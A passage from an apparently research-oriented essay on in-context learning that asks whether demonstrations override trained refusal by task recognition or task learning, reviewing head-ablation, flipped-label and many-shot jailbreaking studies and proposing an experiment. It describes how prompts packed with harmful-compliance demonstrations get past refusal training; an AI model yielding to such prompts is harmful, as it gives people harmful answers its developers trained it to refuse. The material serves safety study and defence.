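learning score = [average over wrong labels y′ of a · (u_y* − u_y′)] / ‖Pa‖

The recognition score measures how much of an attention head's output lies in the task subspace. The learning score measures how strongly that part of the output favours the correct label over the other labels.

Suppose the vector for "positive" is (1, 0, 0), the vector for "negative" is (0, 1, 0), and the third number stands for all other words. A head that outputs (6, 6, 1) has a recognition score of about 8.5 and a learning score of 0, because it raises both labels equally. A head that outputs (1, −1, 0) has a recognition score of only 1.4, but its learning score is also 1.4, the highest possible here.

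A hidden state of (2, 2, 6) favours other words over both labels. Adding (6, 6, 1) gives (8, 8, 7), so the labels overtake the other words, and the angle between the hidden state and the plane falls from 65 to 32 degrees. Then adding (1, −1, 0) gives (9, 7, 7), which favours "positive". A recognition head brings the hidden state closer to the task subspace, and a learning head turns it within that subspace towards the right label.

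An earlier method measured how much each head raised the correct label. It mostly picked out recognition heads, because a head that raises every label also raises the right one. Yang and colleagues' scores avoid this problem but have other flaws. A head that outputs (−6, −6, −1) makes both labels less likely but gets the same recognition score as one that outputs (6, 6, 1). A head that outputs (0.01, −0.01, 0) has almost no effect but gets the top learning score. The scores also miss any effect a head has by changing what later layers do, so only removing the heads can show how much they matter.

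### Where the heads are

Yang and colleagues studied six models with 3 to 34 billion weights. Their seven datasets cover the sentiment of film reviews (two datasets), whether a sentence is subjective, what type of answer a question calls for, and whether one sentence follows from another (three datasets). Every prompt had eight demonstrations. They scored the heads on 50 prompts from each dataset and usually took the top 3%, or about 30 of the 1,024 heads in Llama3-8B. The table shows the average layer of each type of head.

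| Model | Learning heads | Induction heads | Recognition heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 16.9 | 16.7 | 26.2 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 16.9 | 16.7 | 26.1 |
| Llama3.2-3B | 14.5 | 15.7 | 23.0 |
| Qwen2-7B | 19.1 | 18.6 | 24.9 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 46.3 | 44.1 | 56.8 |
| Yi-34B | 36.6 | 38.2 | 47.2 |

Models learn the mapping before they recognise the task. Yang and colleagues explain this seemingly backwards order by how they measure recognition, which is whether the labels score above the rest of the vocabulary. When they read the models' predictions layer by layer, the correct label scored above the wrong ones after only a few layers, but the labels as a group did not score above other words until much later. A model could thus favour "positive" over "negative" well before it favours either word over the rest of the vocabulary.

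This sense of recognition is narrower than the usual one. Todd and colleagues found their most effective heads in the early and middle layers of GPT-J, and added function vectors about a third of the way through each model. So a model may identify the task early and use the late recognition heads mainly to put its answer into the right words.

Recognition heads attend strongly to the labels in the demonstrations, while learning heads attend mostly to the new input. Recognition heads also overlap a great deal with induction heads, so Yang and colleagues conclude that induction heads contribute mainly to recognition. But their definition makes this overlap likely, because it counts any head that attends to the labels in the prompt as an induction head, whichever inputs the labels followed. Halawi and colleagues' score counts only attention that depends on the class of the input, so the two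 findings are compatible.

### Removing the heads

Yang and colleagues tested what the heads do by removing them and measuring both accuracy and the share of answers that were one of the task's labels, right or wrong. Removing the recognition heads from Llama3-8B cut that share from nearly 100% to about 20%, and accuracy collapsed too. Removing the learning heads lowered accuracy by about 30% but reduced the share by only about 10%, so the model still answered with labels but chose among them badly. Guessing among the labels would be right about 40% of the time on these datasets. Removing induction heads had much the same effect as removing recognition heads. The other five models gave similar results.

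They then combined the removals with altered prompts. In one version, they scrambled the letters of the demonstration texts, leaving no mapping to learn. Removing learning heads had little effect, while removing recognition heads was still very damaging. In another version, they kept the texts and replaced the labels with digits. Removing recognition heads had little effect, while removing learning heads did about as much harm as usual.

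The two types of head can therefore fail separately, which is good evidence for two processes. But the result with digits is hard to interpret. Yang and colleagues attribute it to the new labels, for which the old recognition heads are no longer needed. Yet in the Llama models, removing recognition heads found on film reviews also reduced accuracy to nearly zero on two datasets whose labels are "true", "false" and sometimes "maybe". If the heads can handle those labels, it is unclear why they can't handle digits.

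### What the learning heads have learned

Yang and colleagues adopt Pan and colleagues' two terms but define them differently. For Pan and colleagues, a model that relies on a label's familiar meaning is only recognising the task. Under Yang and colleagues' scores, any head that favours the right label counts as a learning head, wherever the mapping came from. In ordinary prompts with familiar labels, the learning heads may therefore be applying what the model already knew.

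Their attention pattern makes this more plausible, since a head that looks mostly at the new review gets little information directly from the demonstrations. The test with digits does not rule it out either. A head could detect that a review is favourable, as it always does, and other parts of the model could match "favourable" to whichever digit the demonstrations used.

Yang and colleagues ran another test that bears on this more directly, in which they flipped the labels in the demonstrations. Removing the learning heads then raised accuracy, which they explain by saying that flipping invalidates the mapping the heads had captured. If the flipped labels count as correct, the heads must have been applying the usual meanings of the words, which would make them part of recognition in Pan and colleagues' sense. If the ordinary labels count as correct, the heads must have learned the flipped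 mapping from the prompt, which is real task learning. Scoring the same answers both ways would show which interpretation is right.

Heads may also be only part of the mechanism. *Task Schema and Binding* (2025) places task recognition in the part of each layer that follows the heads. Copying this part's output, in late layers, from a prompt that pairs names with foods into one that pairs names with sports shifted the model towards foods in 100% of trials. Specific pairings transferred less reliably. Copying a late hidden state from a prompt in which Tim goes with basketball into one in which he goes with tennis made the model answer "basketball" only 62% of the time, and such transfers worked less well for answers with strong priors. These results also suggest that recognition and learning are separate, but they place recognition in a part of the model that Yang and colleagues did not score.

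### Adding the heads' outputs, and the reversal in free text

Yang and colleagues also tested whether the heads' outputs alone could make a model perform a task. For each type of head, they averaged the outputs over 50 prompts with demonstrations and summed the averages into a task vector. They then added this vector halfway through the model as it processed prompts with no demonstrations. On the classification datasets, vectors from recognition heads brought Llama3-8B back to about the accuracy it had with demonstrations, while vectors from learning heads helped less. In the two Qwen models, both types worked equally well, perhaps because those models already recognised the tasks better without help.

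Learning heads may have a weak effect here because of the averaging. A learning head should push towards "positive" for a good review and "negative" for a bad one. These pushes largely cancel when averaged over many reviews, so the vector loses the information that made the head useful.

The ranking reversed when the task was to write a film review of up to 30 words with a given sentiment. Another language model rated each review from 0 to 10, and vectors from learning heads led to higher ratings than vectors from recognition heads. The same happened with book reviews that had to fit descriptions such as "captivating" or "anticlimactic". Yi-34B was an exception for film reviews, which were rated lower with steering than without it. Yang and colleagues argue that free text has no fixed set of labels to recognise, so success depends on applying the right mapping.

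A simpler explanation is possible, because the ratings depended on whether the text was a film review as well as on its sentiment. In one sample without demonstrations or steering, the model wrote a list of questions about the purpose of the review. With the vector from learning heads, it wrote a plain, favourable comment on a film. Much of the improvement may therefore come from doing the right task, which most people would call recognition. The experiment shows that scores based on a few label words can identify different useful heads in free text, but it does not show that these heads learn anything from the demonstrations.

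### An experiment on refusal

These studies support the conclusion that language models have some heads that affect which kind of answer they give and others that affect which answer of that kind they choose, and that demonstrations act through both. For refusal, they do not show that override works through recognition heads, even though override looks like a switch between two behaviours the model already has. Yang and colleagues' method needs a fixed set of labels, while an answer to a refused request is open-ended text.

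For film reviews, they worked around this by using the words "positive" and "negative" to stand in for the whole review. No pair of words does the same for refusing and answering, because an answer can begin with almost anything, even though refusals often begin with stock phrases.

Other studies have scored heads for refusal without a set of labels. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) uses a probe, a simple classifier trained on hidden states, to measure how strongly each head pushes a reasoning model towards refusing or complying, and finds a few heads that strongly reduce refusal. In *When Thinking Backfires* (2025), removing heads linked to refusal lowered refusal more than removing random heads did. Single heads may matter little, since *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) removed each of the 336 heads of a small Qwen model in turn and found no change in refusal. None of these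 studies varied demonstrations, and searches turned up no head-level study of refusal that does.

Such an experiment would need demonstrations in which the assistant answers some requests and declines others. The requests could all be harmless. The assistant might answer questions about gardening and decline questions about cookery, with the rule reversed in half the prompts so that the model cannot know it in advance. Let d be the probe's direction from refusing to answering, and let a again be what a head adds, now at the position where the reply begins. Each head would get two scores:

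general push = average of a · d when most demonstrations are answers − average when most are refusals, with subjects and replies paired at random

selective push = average of a · d for requests the rule says to answer − average for requests it says to decline

Task recognition only requires a head to respond to how often the assistant answers, whatever the subject, and heads with a strong general push do this. Heads with a strong selective push respond to which requests the assistant answers, so they must use the pairing of each request with its response.

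The researcher would then remove each group and measure how often the model answers standard test sets of harmful requests, with and without demonstrations of compliance in the prompt. The accounts make different predictions:

| Heads removed | If override is recognition | If override is learning |
|---|---|---|
| General push | Refusal returns | Override persists |
| Selective push | Override persists | Refusal returns |
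| Random | Override persists | Override persists |

If removing the selective heads brought refusal back, that would be strong evidence for task learning, because task recognition does not need those heads. If removing the general heads brought refusal back, that would be weaker evidence for recognition, because the model could also have learned to answer everything, which does not require telling requests apart.

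A model that has lost important heads may respond to a harmful request with nonsense, which doesn't count as answering it. The researcher would therefore need to judge whole replies and check that the model still answers harmless requests well. Wang's results are a reason to test heads that make answering more likely separately from heads that make it less likely.

Halawi and colleagues' method of applying the probe after each layer could show when the demonstrations take effect. If the model still leaned towards refusing halfway through its layers and switched only in the late ones, the demonstrations would be acting much as wrong labels did in GPT-J, by overriding a response the model had already begun to form.

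## Whether demonstrations can overturn a trained habit

Wrong labels in a prompt conflict with what the model learned in training, and so do examples of an assistant answering requests that the model was trained to refuse. Experiments with wrong labels are therefore the closest harmless analogue to overriding refusal training with demonstrations. Using them to make predictions about refusal first requires deciding what the "task" is when a model refuses.

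### What the task is when a model refuses

Suppose developers have trained an assistant to decline medical and legal questions. A prompt shows an assistant answering a series of questions, then ends with a legal one.

The task is probably more than answering questions, although pretraining text contains many examples of that. If it were only that, any answered question would be evidence for the task, and answers about cooking should weaken refusal as much as answers about medicine. A long chat about recipes would then gradually undo refusal training, which is hard to believe.

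The task might instead be to play a particular assistant, either a cautious one or an unrestricted one. Both would answer questions about cookery, so those answers barely help to tell them apart. Suppose the unrestricted assistant answers 99% of cookery questions and 90% of medical questions, while the cautious one answers 98% and 2%. Each medical answer then multiplies the odds in favour of the unrestricted assistant by 45, and each cookery answer by 1.01. Starting from odds of one to a million, an ideal Bayesian learner would need four medical answers or about 1,360 cookery answers to favour the unrestricted assistant. These numbers are invented, and real models update less neatly. Medical answers should also make legal answers more likely, since the same assistant gives both.

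A third possibility is that the task is a rule about which requests to answer. Answered medical questions then contradict the rule for medicine, but whether they also count as evidence against it for law depends on how the model generalises.

| What the task is | After answered cookery questions | After answered medical questions |
|---|---|---|
| Answering questions | Legal answers more likely | Legal answers more likely |
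| Playing an assistant | Almost no change | Legal answers much more likely |
| Following a rule about requests | Almost no change | Medical answers more likely, legal answers perhaps slightly |

Task recognition can explain how demonstrations override a trained habit if the task is answering questions or playing an assistant, because pretraining contains both. If the task is a rule about which requests to answer, whether the model recognises it or has to learn it depends on the rule. "Answer everything" is probably familiar from pretraining, but "answer medical questions and decline legal ones" may be new, and a model would then have to learn it from which requests are answered in the demonstrations.

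### Flipped labels and model size

In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Jerry Wei, Jason Wei and colleagues (2023) gave models 32 demonstrations for each two-label task and flipped a growing share of the labels. They scored the answers against the ordinary labels, so a capable model that followed fully flipped demonstrations would score close to 0%. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% accuracy with correct labels to 22.5% with every label flipped. The original GPT-3 models fell only to about chance. Wei and colleagues concluded that the ability to override the usual meanings of labels emerges with scale, even though larger models presumably hold those meanings more firmly.

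They also compared Google's PaLM models with Flan-PaLM, versions fine-tuned to follow instructions. When every label was flipped, PaLM's accuracy fell as low as 31%, while no Flan-PaLM model did worse than guessing. But when the labels were "foo" and "bar", Flan-PaLM did better than PaLM, by 9.6% at the smallest size. Wei and colleagues inferred that instruction tuning makes models better at learning new mappings, but increases their reliance on familiar meanings even more. This may not hold for every kind of fine-tuning, since text-davinci-002, which readily followed flipped labels, was also instruction-tuned.

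Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023), in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, disputed the idea that small models ignore flipped labels. They tested Llama, Llama 2 and Falcon models, recording predictions after every demonstration until the prompt was full. Even models with 7 billion weights shifted towards the flipped labels, and they often predicted them with accuracy well above chance. However, the models remained less certain than they were with ordinary labels, and adding demonstrations eventually stopped narrowing this gap. Telling the models that the labels were flipped helped early in the prompt but not later.

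Kossen and colleagues concluded that demonstrations cannot overcome the effect of label meanings learned in pretraining. The evidence is stronger for a lasting effect on the model's confidence than on its choice of label. They measured the effect on confidence as a gap in entropy, which is higher when a model spreads its probability over more labels. Larger models didn't reliably have a smaller gap. For film reviews, it was 0.52 in the smallest Llama 2 model and 0.17 in the largest, but for news topics it grew from 0.75 to 1.00.

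The plateau might also have been due to short prompts, since these models could read only a few thousand tokens. *Many-shot in-context learning* (Agarwal, Singh et al., 2024) used much longer prompts and found that hundreds of demonstrations can override biases from pretraining, including the usual meanings of labels. Several hundred demonstrations may therefore override a prior that 30 barely shift.

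### Repeats on newer models

*Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (Krishna Kumar, 2025) tested eight open models with 1 to 12 billion parameters and reported that they never overrode the meanings of labels. However, the reported override rate is zero by definition, because it counts answers that match both the correct label and the flipped label, and no answer can match both.

His other figures are more useful. Without demonstrations, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct labelled 90.4% of film review sentences correctly. After eight flipped demonstrations, it gave the flipped label 52.6% of the time. The demonstrations had roughly cancelled the model's habit without reversing it, and their effect was still growing, since a single flipped demonstration lowered accuracy by only 5 to 10 points. On news topics, the model gave the correct label 43.9% of the time and the flipped one 20.8%, so about a third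 of its answers matched neither. Demonstrations can evidently disrupt an old mapping before they establish a new one. The prompts also still used the label's usual name, which may have helped preserve the old mapping.

*Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (Wang, Tse and Zhu, 2025) casts doubt on a strict size threshold. The study gave consistently flipped labels to seven models of about a billion weights, including Gemma 3 and Llama 3.2, and all of them improved with up to 32 demonstrations. But it measured improvement against the same model with no demonstrations. When flipped labels count as correct, a model that labels text in the usual way starts out below chance, so it could improve just by labeling more randomly.

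*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) better explains what changes with model size. It measures how strongly a model prefers one label to another, and splits this margin into a part R that follows the demonstrations and a part P that follows the meanings of the words. With ordinary labels, both parts favour the demonstrated label, so its margin is R + P. With flipped labels, P favours the other label, so the margin is R − P. In Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, both parts grew with size, but R grew faster.

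Suppose R is 1 and P is 2 in a small model, and R is 4 and P is 3 in a larger one. The flipped-label margin rises from −1 to 1, so the larger model follows the demonstrations even though its prior is stronger. Because accuracy changes sharply when the margin crosses zero, a gradual change could look like a new ability that appears at a certain size. *Why Larger Language Models Do In-context Learning Differently?* (2024), an earlier replication, also found that larger models were easier to sway with flipped labels, in both base and chat versions.

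Newer work also supports the view that old meanings persist. *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (2025) reversed "yes" and "no" in a task about whether a series of steps leads back to the starting point. Demonstrations alone worked badly, while fine-tuning worked much better. In *Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets* (2026), a word's familiar meaning kept interfering after the prompt had redefined it, even where the interference did not show up in accuracy. Krishna Kumar's largest model had 12 billion weights and the largest Qwen3 model in the circuit study had 8 billion, so neither study can show how flipped labels would affect the largest current systems.

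Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested larger models on images in *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors*. Some pictures contradicted prior knowledge, such as one of a peacock with three legs. When asked how many legs were visible, models often answered two. Sixteen demonstrations with correct answers for other pictures raised accuracy on pictures that contradicted prior knowledge by 27.2 points in a Qwen3-VL model with 235 billion weights and by 15.1 points in one with 32 billion. Models with 4 and 8 billion weights gained less. Accuracy changed by less than three points on pictures consistent with prior knowledge, so the demonstrations had done more than teach the answer format.

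### Where the analogy with refusal fails

Refusal may be more like the peacock example than like flipped labels. In the peacock example, the model can already answer in two ways, by recalling what peacocks look like or by counting the legs in the picture, and the demonstrations favour counting. A model that refuses can also already answer questions. With flipped labels, the model has to do something less natural, which is to keep the familiar distinction between good and bad reviews while swapping the words for them.

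Flipped labels contradict associations that a model learned throughout pretraining, whereas examples of compliance contradict a habit from fine-tuning and largely agree with pretraining. Refusals can also be a small part of the fine-tuning data. Flipped-label experiments may therefore overstate how many demonstrations are needed to override refusal training. They could also understate it, because developers can train models specifically to resist examples of harmful compliance but have no reason to train them to resist flipped labels. Kossen and colleagues tested no models trained with human feedback, so their plateau is weak evidence of how strong a habit such training creates.

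A flipped-label prompt also normally shows both labels, so the model can learn which inputs go with which label, whereas a prompt in which the assistant answers every request shows only one kind of response. A model could continue that pattern without learning any rule. Models can copy even in classification. *In-Context Fixation* (2026) reports that models with 0.8 to 8 billion weights choose their answers from the labels in the demonstrations even when those labels are nonsense. A model that opens its reply the way the demonstrated replies open might similarly be copying their form.

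Finally, the two experiments have different thresholds for success. A model must give the flipped label more than half the time to count as overriding a label's meaning, but a model that answers 5% of the harmful requests it used to refuse is already a problem. The loss of confidence that Kossen and colleagues measured therefore matters more for refusal than for classification, because a randomly sampled reply can answer the request even when refusal is still more likely.

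### What each account predicts

The table shows how each change would affect whether demonstrations override the trained habit, both if the model is only recognising a task it knows and if it is learning a new mapping from the demonstrations.

| Change | Task recognition | Task learning |
|---|---|---|
| More demonstrations | Override rises, then levels off once the behaviour is clear | Override keeps rising while examples add detail to the rule |
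| Larger model | Little change, unless the prior also changes | Override becomes easier |
| Shuffling which requests get answers | No effect | Override loses its selectivity |
| Requests on new topics | Override spreads widely | Override weakens with distance from the examples |
| Lower prior for complying | More demonstrations needed | Slower start, but the mapping can still form |
| Behaviour absent from pretraining | No override | Override possible if the model has the necessary skills |

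The first prediction for recognition is that, as evidence accumulates and one behaviour becomes nearly certain, further demonstrations add little. *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (2026) used artificial tasks in which only some demonstrations distinguish the intended task from its rivals, and found that evidence grew linearly with the number of demonstrations, at a rate that depended on the share of distinguishing ones. A learner can keep improving because each example may reveal another part of the rule, as with the rising scores in Pan and colleagues' ABSTRACT condition.

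In practice, the shape of the curve is weak evidence for either account. A very low prior can make recognition slow, and a rule as simple as "answer everything" takes little learning. A plateau doesn't distinguish the two accounts either, since Kossen and colleagues found one with flipped labels, where models could improve only by learning how inputs and labels were paired.

Pan and colleagues' RANDOM scores stayed flat as models grew, so if demonstrations work through recognition, model size should have little effect. The flipped-label results, by contrast, suggest that larger models learn new mappings more readily. But the largest model Bigelow and colleagues tested was also the quickest to adopt personas, which it presumably already knew. Recognition may therefore also speed up with size, at least for behaviours that models rarely show by default.

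Shuffling distinguishes task recognition from task learning most clearly because it follows from Pan and colleagues' definition. If the assistant in a prompt answers medical questions and declines legal ones, randomly reassigning the answers and refusals should not affect a model that only recognises how willing the assistant is to answer, but a model that had learned to treat the two subjects differently should stop doing so.

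If examples in the prompt activate a behaviour the model stored in pretraining, how far their effect transfers depends on how general that behaviour is. If the model stored a general behaviour, such as an assistant that answers everything, examples from one subject should activate it in all subjects. If the model instead learns the behaviour from the examples, it has direct evidence only about similar requests, so its willingness to answer should decline as new requests become less similar. It could still learn the general rule from varied examples, so wide transfer is weaker evidence for recognition than narrow transfer is for learning.

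Lowering a task's prior makes recognition slower, as the crossing-point formula implies, but priors also slow learning. In Kossen and colleagues' tests, models learned arbitrary labels such as "A" and "B" more slowly than ordinary labels but faster than flipped ones. The two accounts' predictions differ only when the prior is exactly zero. Recognition would then fail, but a learner could still build the mapping if it could produce the individual answers.

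The same reasoning applies to a behaviour that pretraining never contained. Kossen and colleagues tested this by asking models to identify who wrote each of a set of private messages between two of the researchers. No pretraining text could have contained this mapping, yet every model but one did better than guessing. However, Wang, Wu and colleagues found that demonstrations did not consistently help models count between 8 and 16 simple shapes, which models do unreliably. So a model can use skills it has to learn a new mapping, but a few examples may not supply a missing skill. For refusal, this would matter mainly if developers had kept the relevant material out of pretraining, and then the model might also lack the knowledge to give a harmful answer.

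### What override costs and what training could block

Demonstrations can override a trained habit under both accounts, but the accounts imply different numbers of demonstrations. If the model recognises a behaviour, the number depends mostly on how improbable training made that behaviour and how clearly each example points to it. If the model has to learn a rule, the number also depends on how complicated the rule is. The two numbers may be almost equal when the demonstrations show the assistant answering everything, and may differ most when they show it answering only certain requests.

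The greater difference is in what training would have to change. Under task recognition, developers could protect a model by making compliance so improbable that no prompt that fits in its context window could elicit it, or by making the model unable to identify the behaviour that the demonstrations call for. The second possibility has some experimental support, though from instructions rather than demonstrations. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) trained models to take one side in everyday decisions, such as favouring individualism over collectivism, and then instructed them to take the other.

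As training went on, the models followed these instructions less often, even on topics left out of training. They also became worse at identifying which of two answers expressed the opposing view. Most failures to follow an instruction occurred on questions where the model could no longer tell the answers apart, so few were simple refusals to switch sides. This suggests that training can both change a model's default and make the alternative hard to elicit with a prompt.

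It did not permanently remove the alternative. Dierking and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1 models that scored near zero on both measures, training them only to identify which answer expressed which view. After a few updates, both scores rose above 90% on new questions, while the models mostly kept their trained default. The two kinds of prompt were worded similarly, which may have helped. This form of protection would also be hard to apply to refusal, because a useful assistant constantly has to recognise and produce answers. Training would have to hide the behaviour of answering harmful requests while leaving ordinary answering intact.

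If override is task learning, hiding an old behaviour will not prevent its return, because demonstrations can teach it again. Training would have to change how the model uses demonstrations, and it can weaken or strengthen that use. Instruction tuning left Flan-PaLM worse than PaLM at following flipped labels. *Spectrum Tuning* (2025) finds that instruction-tuned models adapt less well to tasks that depend heavily on the examples, though examples can still bring out their general abilities. In *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023), fine-tuning on arbitrary labels restored much of the ability to follow flipped labels, although the fine-tuning data contained none.

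Ordinary instruction tuning may preserve much of the mechanism through which demonstrations influence a model. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* identifies 189 attention heads that carry this influence in a Qwen3 base model with 4 billion weights. In the instruction-tuned version, the same heads alone preserved 79% of the influence, while a random set of the same size preserved none. Suppressing these heads would presumably make the model worse at learning harmless tasks from examples. Developers could instead train the model to disregard demonstrations only when they show harmful compliance, but the model would have to detect harm in subjects that its refusal training did not cover.

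## What fine-tuning changes: the prior on a behaviour or the ability to learn it

Refusal training could lower the model's prior on complying, or it could make the model learn less from each demonstration. Under the log-odds formula, a lower prior only delays the point at which demonstrations override the training, whereas learning less from each one might prevent the override. A single refusal rate cannot distinguish these effects, so researchers track the probability of a harmful reply as demonstrations are added and compare the curves before and after training.

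### Intercept and exponent

Anil, Durmus and colleagues, in *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (2024), plotted such curves for prompts with up to 256 demonstrations of harmful compliance. On average, the negative log-likelihood of a harmful reply followed a power law:

negative log-likelihood = C × n^(−α) + F

Here n is the number of demonstrations, C is the intercept, α is the exponent and F is a floor that does not depend on n. (This α is not the discount in the log-odds formula.) If F is zero, the curve is a straight line on log-log axes, where C sets the line's height and α its steepness.

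Suppose C is 10, α is 0.5 and F is zero. The negative log-likelihood then falls to 0.7, a probability of about one half, after 204 demonstrations. Doubling the intercept raises that number to 816. Halving the exponent raises it to about 41,600, and an exponent of zero means that demonstrations never have any effect. (The numbers are invented.)

The curves had the same form on six harmless tasks, including quiz questions, common-sense questions and logic problems. Anil and colleagues take this as some evidence that override and ordinary in-context learning share a mechanism, in which case it would be hard to block one without damaging the other. The resemblance is weak evidence, though, because they also describe two ways induction heads could produce power laws.

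Within the Claude 2.0 family, larger models had larger exponents and needed fewer demonstrations. This fits the task-learning account, but task recognition may also be faster in larger models.

Anil and colleagues then tracked how the curves changed during ordinary supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The intercept rose, so models became less likely to give a harmful reply without demonstrations, but the exponent did not fall. When they trained models to reply safely after up to ten harmful demonstrations, again only the intercept moved. The floor F, which could have capped the effect of demonstrations, did not change noticeably. According to Anthropic's summary, *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024), this kind of fine-tuning "merely delayed" the harmful replies.

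All the models in the study date from 2023, and developers have since changed how they train models to refuse. The power law also has no term for the model's prior, so it describes how fast the curve falls without separating the prior's effect from that of learning from the prompt.

### A law with a term for the prior

Arora and colleagues derived a curve from Bayes' rule that does separate them. Call the task behind the demonstrations "+" and everything else the model considers possible "−". The probability that the model gives to the next example, after n demonstrations, is

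[ρ⁺ × (P⁺)^(Kn+1) + ρ⁻ × (P⁻)^(Kn+1)] / [ρ⁺ × (P⁺)^(Kn) + ρ⁻ × (P⁻)^(Kn)]

The priors are ρ⁺ and ρ⁻. P⁺ is the probability of a typical example under the right task, and P⁻ is its probability under the alternatives. K is the learning efficiency, the number of ideal Bayesian updates that one demonstration is equivalent to.

The formula comes from applying Bayes' rule once per demonstration, assuming for simplicity that all demonstrations are identical. The same update repeats each time, so the probabilities appear as powers. The extra 1 in the top line accounts for the example the model is about to predict. Unlike the log-odds formula, this law does not discount later demonstrations.

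Each demonstration multiplies the odds in favour of the right task by (P⁺/P⁻)^K. If P⁺ is larger than P⁻, the prediction approaches P⁺ with enough demonstrations, whatever the prior was. The table shows what would happen if training changed one parameter at a time, starting from prior odds of 1:1,000, P⁺ = 0.8, P⁻ = 0.1 and K = 0.1, which are also invented numbers.

| Change to the model | Demonstrations until the odds are even | Probability of a typical example after very many demonstrations |
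|---|---|---|
| None | 33 | 0.8 |
| Prior odds cut to 1:1,000,000 | 66 | 0.8 |
| K halved to 0.05 | 66 | 0.8 |
| P⁺ halved to 0.4 | 50 | 0.4 |

Arora and colleagues interpret P⁺ as the model's knowledge of the task. They asked whether post-training changes only the prior or also this knowledge.

They first tested the Bayesian law on small GPT-2-style networks with up to 16 layers, trained on GINC, the synthetic dataset with five tasks. They compared it with a power law, a bounded power law and a logistic curve. All four fitted complete curves about equally well, with a typical error of just under 3% of the average value. When they fitted each law to only the first 5% of a curve and predicted the rest, the Bayesian law had the lowest error, at 4.9%, against 6.2% for the power law, 8.1% for the logistic curve and 11.4% for the bounded power law.

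### Suppressing a task in small models

To imitate safety training, Arora and colleagues chose one of the five GINC tasks as the favoured task and fine-tuned the networks only on text from it. They varied the amount of fine-tuning text from 1% to 100% of the data in five passes of pretraining. They then gave the networks demonstrations from each task and fitted the law again.

A little fine-tuning barely changed the priors. Past a certain amount, nearly all the prior probability jumped to the favoured task, though larger networks needed more fine-tuning to reach this point. The networks retained their knowledge of the other four tasks after a little fine-tuning but lost some of it after more, so prolonged supervised fine-tuning did more than lower the prior on those tasks.

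DPO changed knowledge more. The chosen continuation came from the favoured task and the rejected one from another task. P⁺ changed for all five tasks, falling even for the favoured one. The DPO loss allows this because it depends only on the difference between the changes in the two continuations' log-probabilities. If training lowers the log-probability of the chosen continuation by 1 and that of the rejected one by 5, the difference grows by 4 and the loss falls, although both continuations have become less likely. All four laws fitted the curves less well with more DPO.

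In these networks, small amounts of supervised fine-tuning changed the prior and left knowledge intact, whereas DPO damaged that knowledge. The results therefore do not support a general rule that post-training changes only the prior. However, this damage is a poor model for safety training, because DPO also made the networks worse at the task they were supposed to prefer.

The experiment also differs from refusal training because a GINC network that favours one task favours it everywhere, while an assistant has to refuse some requests and answer the rest. The law would also have missed any protection that came from slowing learning on the suppressed tasks alone. It has a single K for all five tasks, so the slowdown would have appeared in the fitted priors or probabilities instead.

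### Llama before and after instruction tuning

Arora and colleagues also fitted the laws to seven instruction-tuned Gemma and Llama models with 1 to 405 billion weights. They used two reasoning benchmarks, three personality tests and a set of harmful requests based on HarmBench, and filled each model's context window with demonstrations. The errors were much larger than on GINC, averaging 16.0% for the logistic curve, 16.3% for the Bayesian law, 16.4% for the bounded power law and 16.8% for the power law. Most of these differences were not statistically significant. Arora and colleagues accept that they have not proved language models are Bayesian learners, since laws with no Bayesian basis fit equally well.

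Arora and colleagues then compared Llama 3.1 8B Base, which is only pretrained, with its Instruct version. In the fits, Instruct had lower priors on harmful replies and on the three unpleasant personalities. But with enough demonstrations, the posterior in both versions rose until it levelled off near its maximum. They conclude that instruction tuning changes the prior over tasks but not the knowledge of them, perhaps because tuning uses so much less computing power than pretraining.

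The fitting procedure guarantees part of this result. It keeps P⁺ above P⁻, so every demonstration raises the odds of the demonstrated task, and the posterior approaches 1 in a long enough prompt. The fits can therefore show how soon the posterior levels off, but not whether it does. The raw probabilities are better evidence because they don't depend on the law, and they show that tuning failed to prevent override in long prompts.

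A posterior near 1 means that the model has identified the task, but a harmful reply may still be far from certain, because its probability is then P⁺, which tuning could have lowered. If tuning changed only the prior, P⁺ and K would be the same in Base and Instruct, and one result suggests that they may not be. Instruct was better than Base at learning from demonstrations overall, but not on the harmful requests. A lower prior might explain this exception, but tuning also lowered the priors on the unpleasant personalities, and Instruct was still better than Base at learning those.

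Arora and colleagues agree with Anil and colleagues that, in practice, ordinary fine-tuning delays the point at which examples in the prompt override it. Arora and colleagues' explanation for the delay is less secure, because it depends on preferring the Bayesian law to a logistic curve that fits the same data and contains no prior.

### Skills that fine-tuning hides

Models often seem to lose skills when developers fine-tune them on something else. According to the task inference hypothesis, the model keeps the skill but no longer infers from the prompt that the task calls for it. Fine-tuning would then act much like a change of prior, and a prompt that identified the task clearly enough could get the model to use the skill again.

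*Refine Large Language Model Fine-tuning via Instruction Vector* (2024) similarly finds that fine-tuning mostly adds specialised patterns of reasoning and does not erase earlier skills. It proposes that an internal variable determines whether a model can handle a given instruction, and that forgetting happens when fine-tuning suppresses the associated computation.

The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) cites work that describes safety fine-tuning in the same terms, as a "wrapper" around capabilities that remain in the model. Later fine-tuning on an unrelated task can then unintentionally bring back the suppressed behaviour.

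How well a trained behaviour lasts seems to depend partly on when training introduces it. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) reports that harmless supervised fine-tuning can erase a behaviour taught by earlier fine-tuning while leaving the model's capabilities intact. The behaviour survived better when the researchers taught it in midtraining, a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning, or mixed in data from the model itself.

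These studies show that fine-tuning often leaves the old behaviour in the weights, but not that demonstrations can elicit it. Some behaviours that return easily after further fine-tuning may not return with any prompt.

### Training against long harmful prompts

Panickssery, who had worked on the study with Anil, later found a way to change the exponent. In *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, Ackerman and Panickssery (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on about 4,000 examples. Some contained 8 to 65 demonstrations of an assistant giving harmful answers or insulting the user, followed by a proper reply, and training rewarded the model only for that reply. The rest were ordinary conversations and a few number sequences to complete, included so that the model would keep its general ability to learn from examples.

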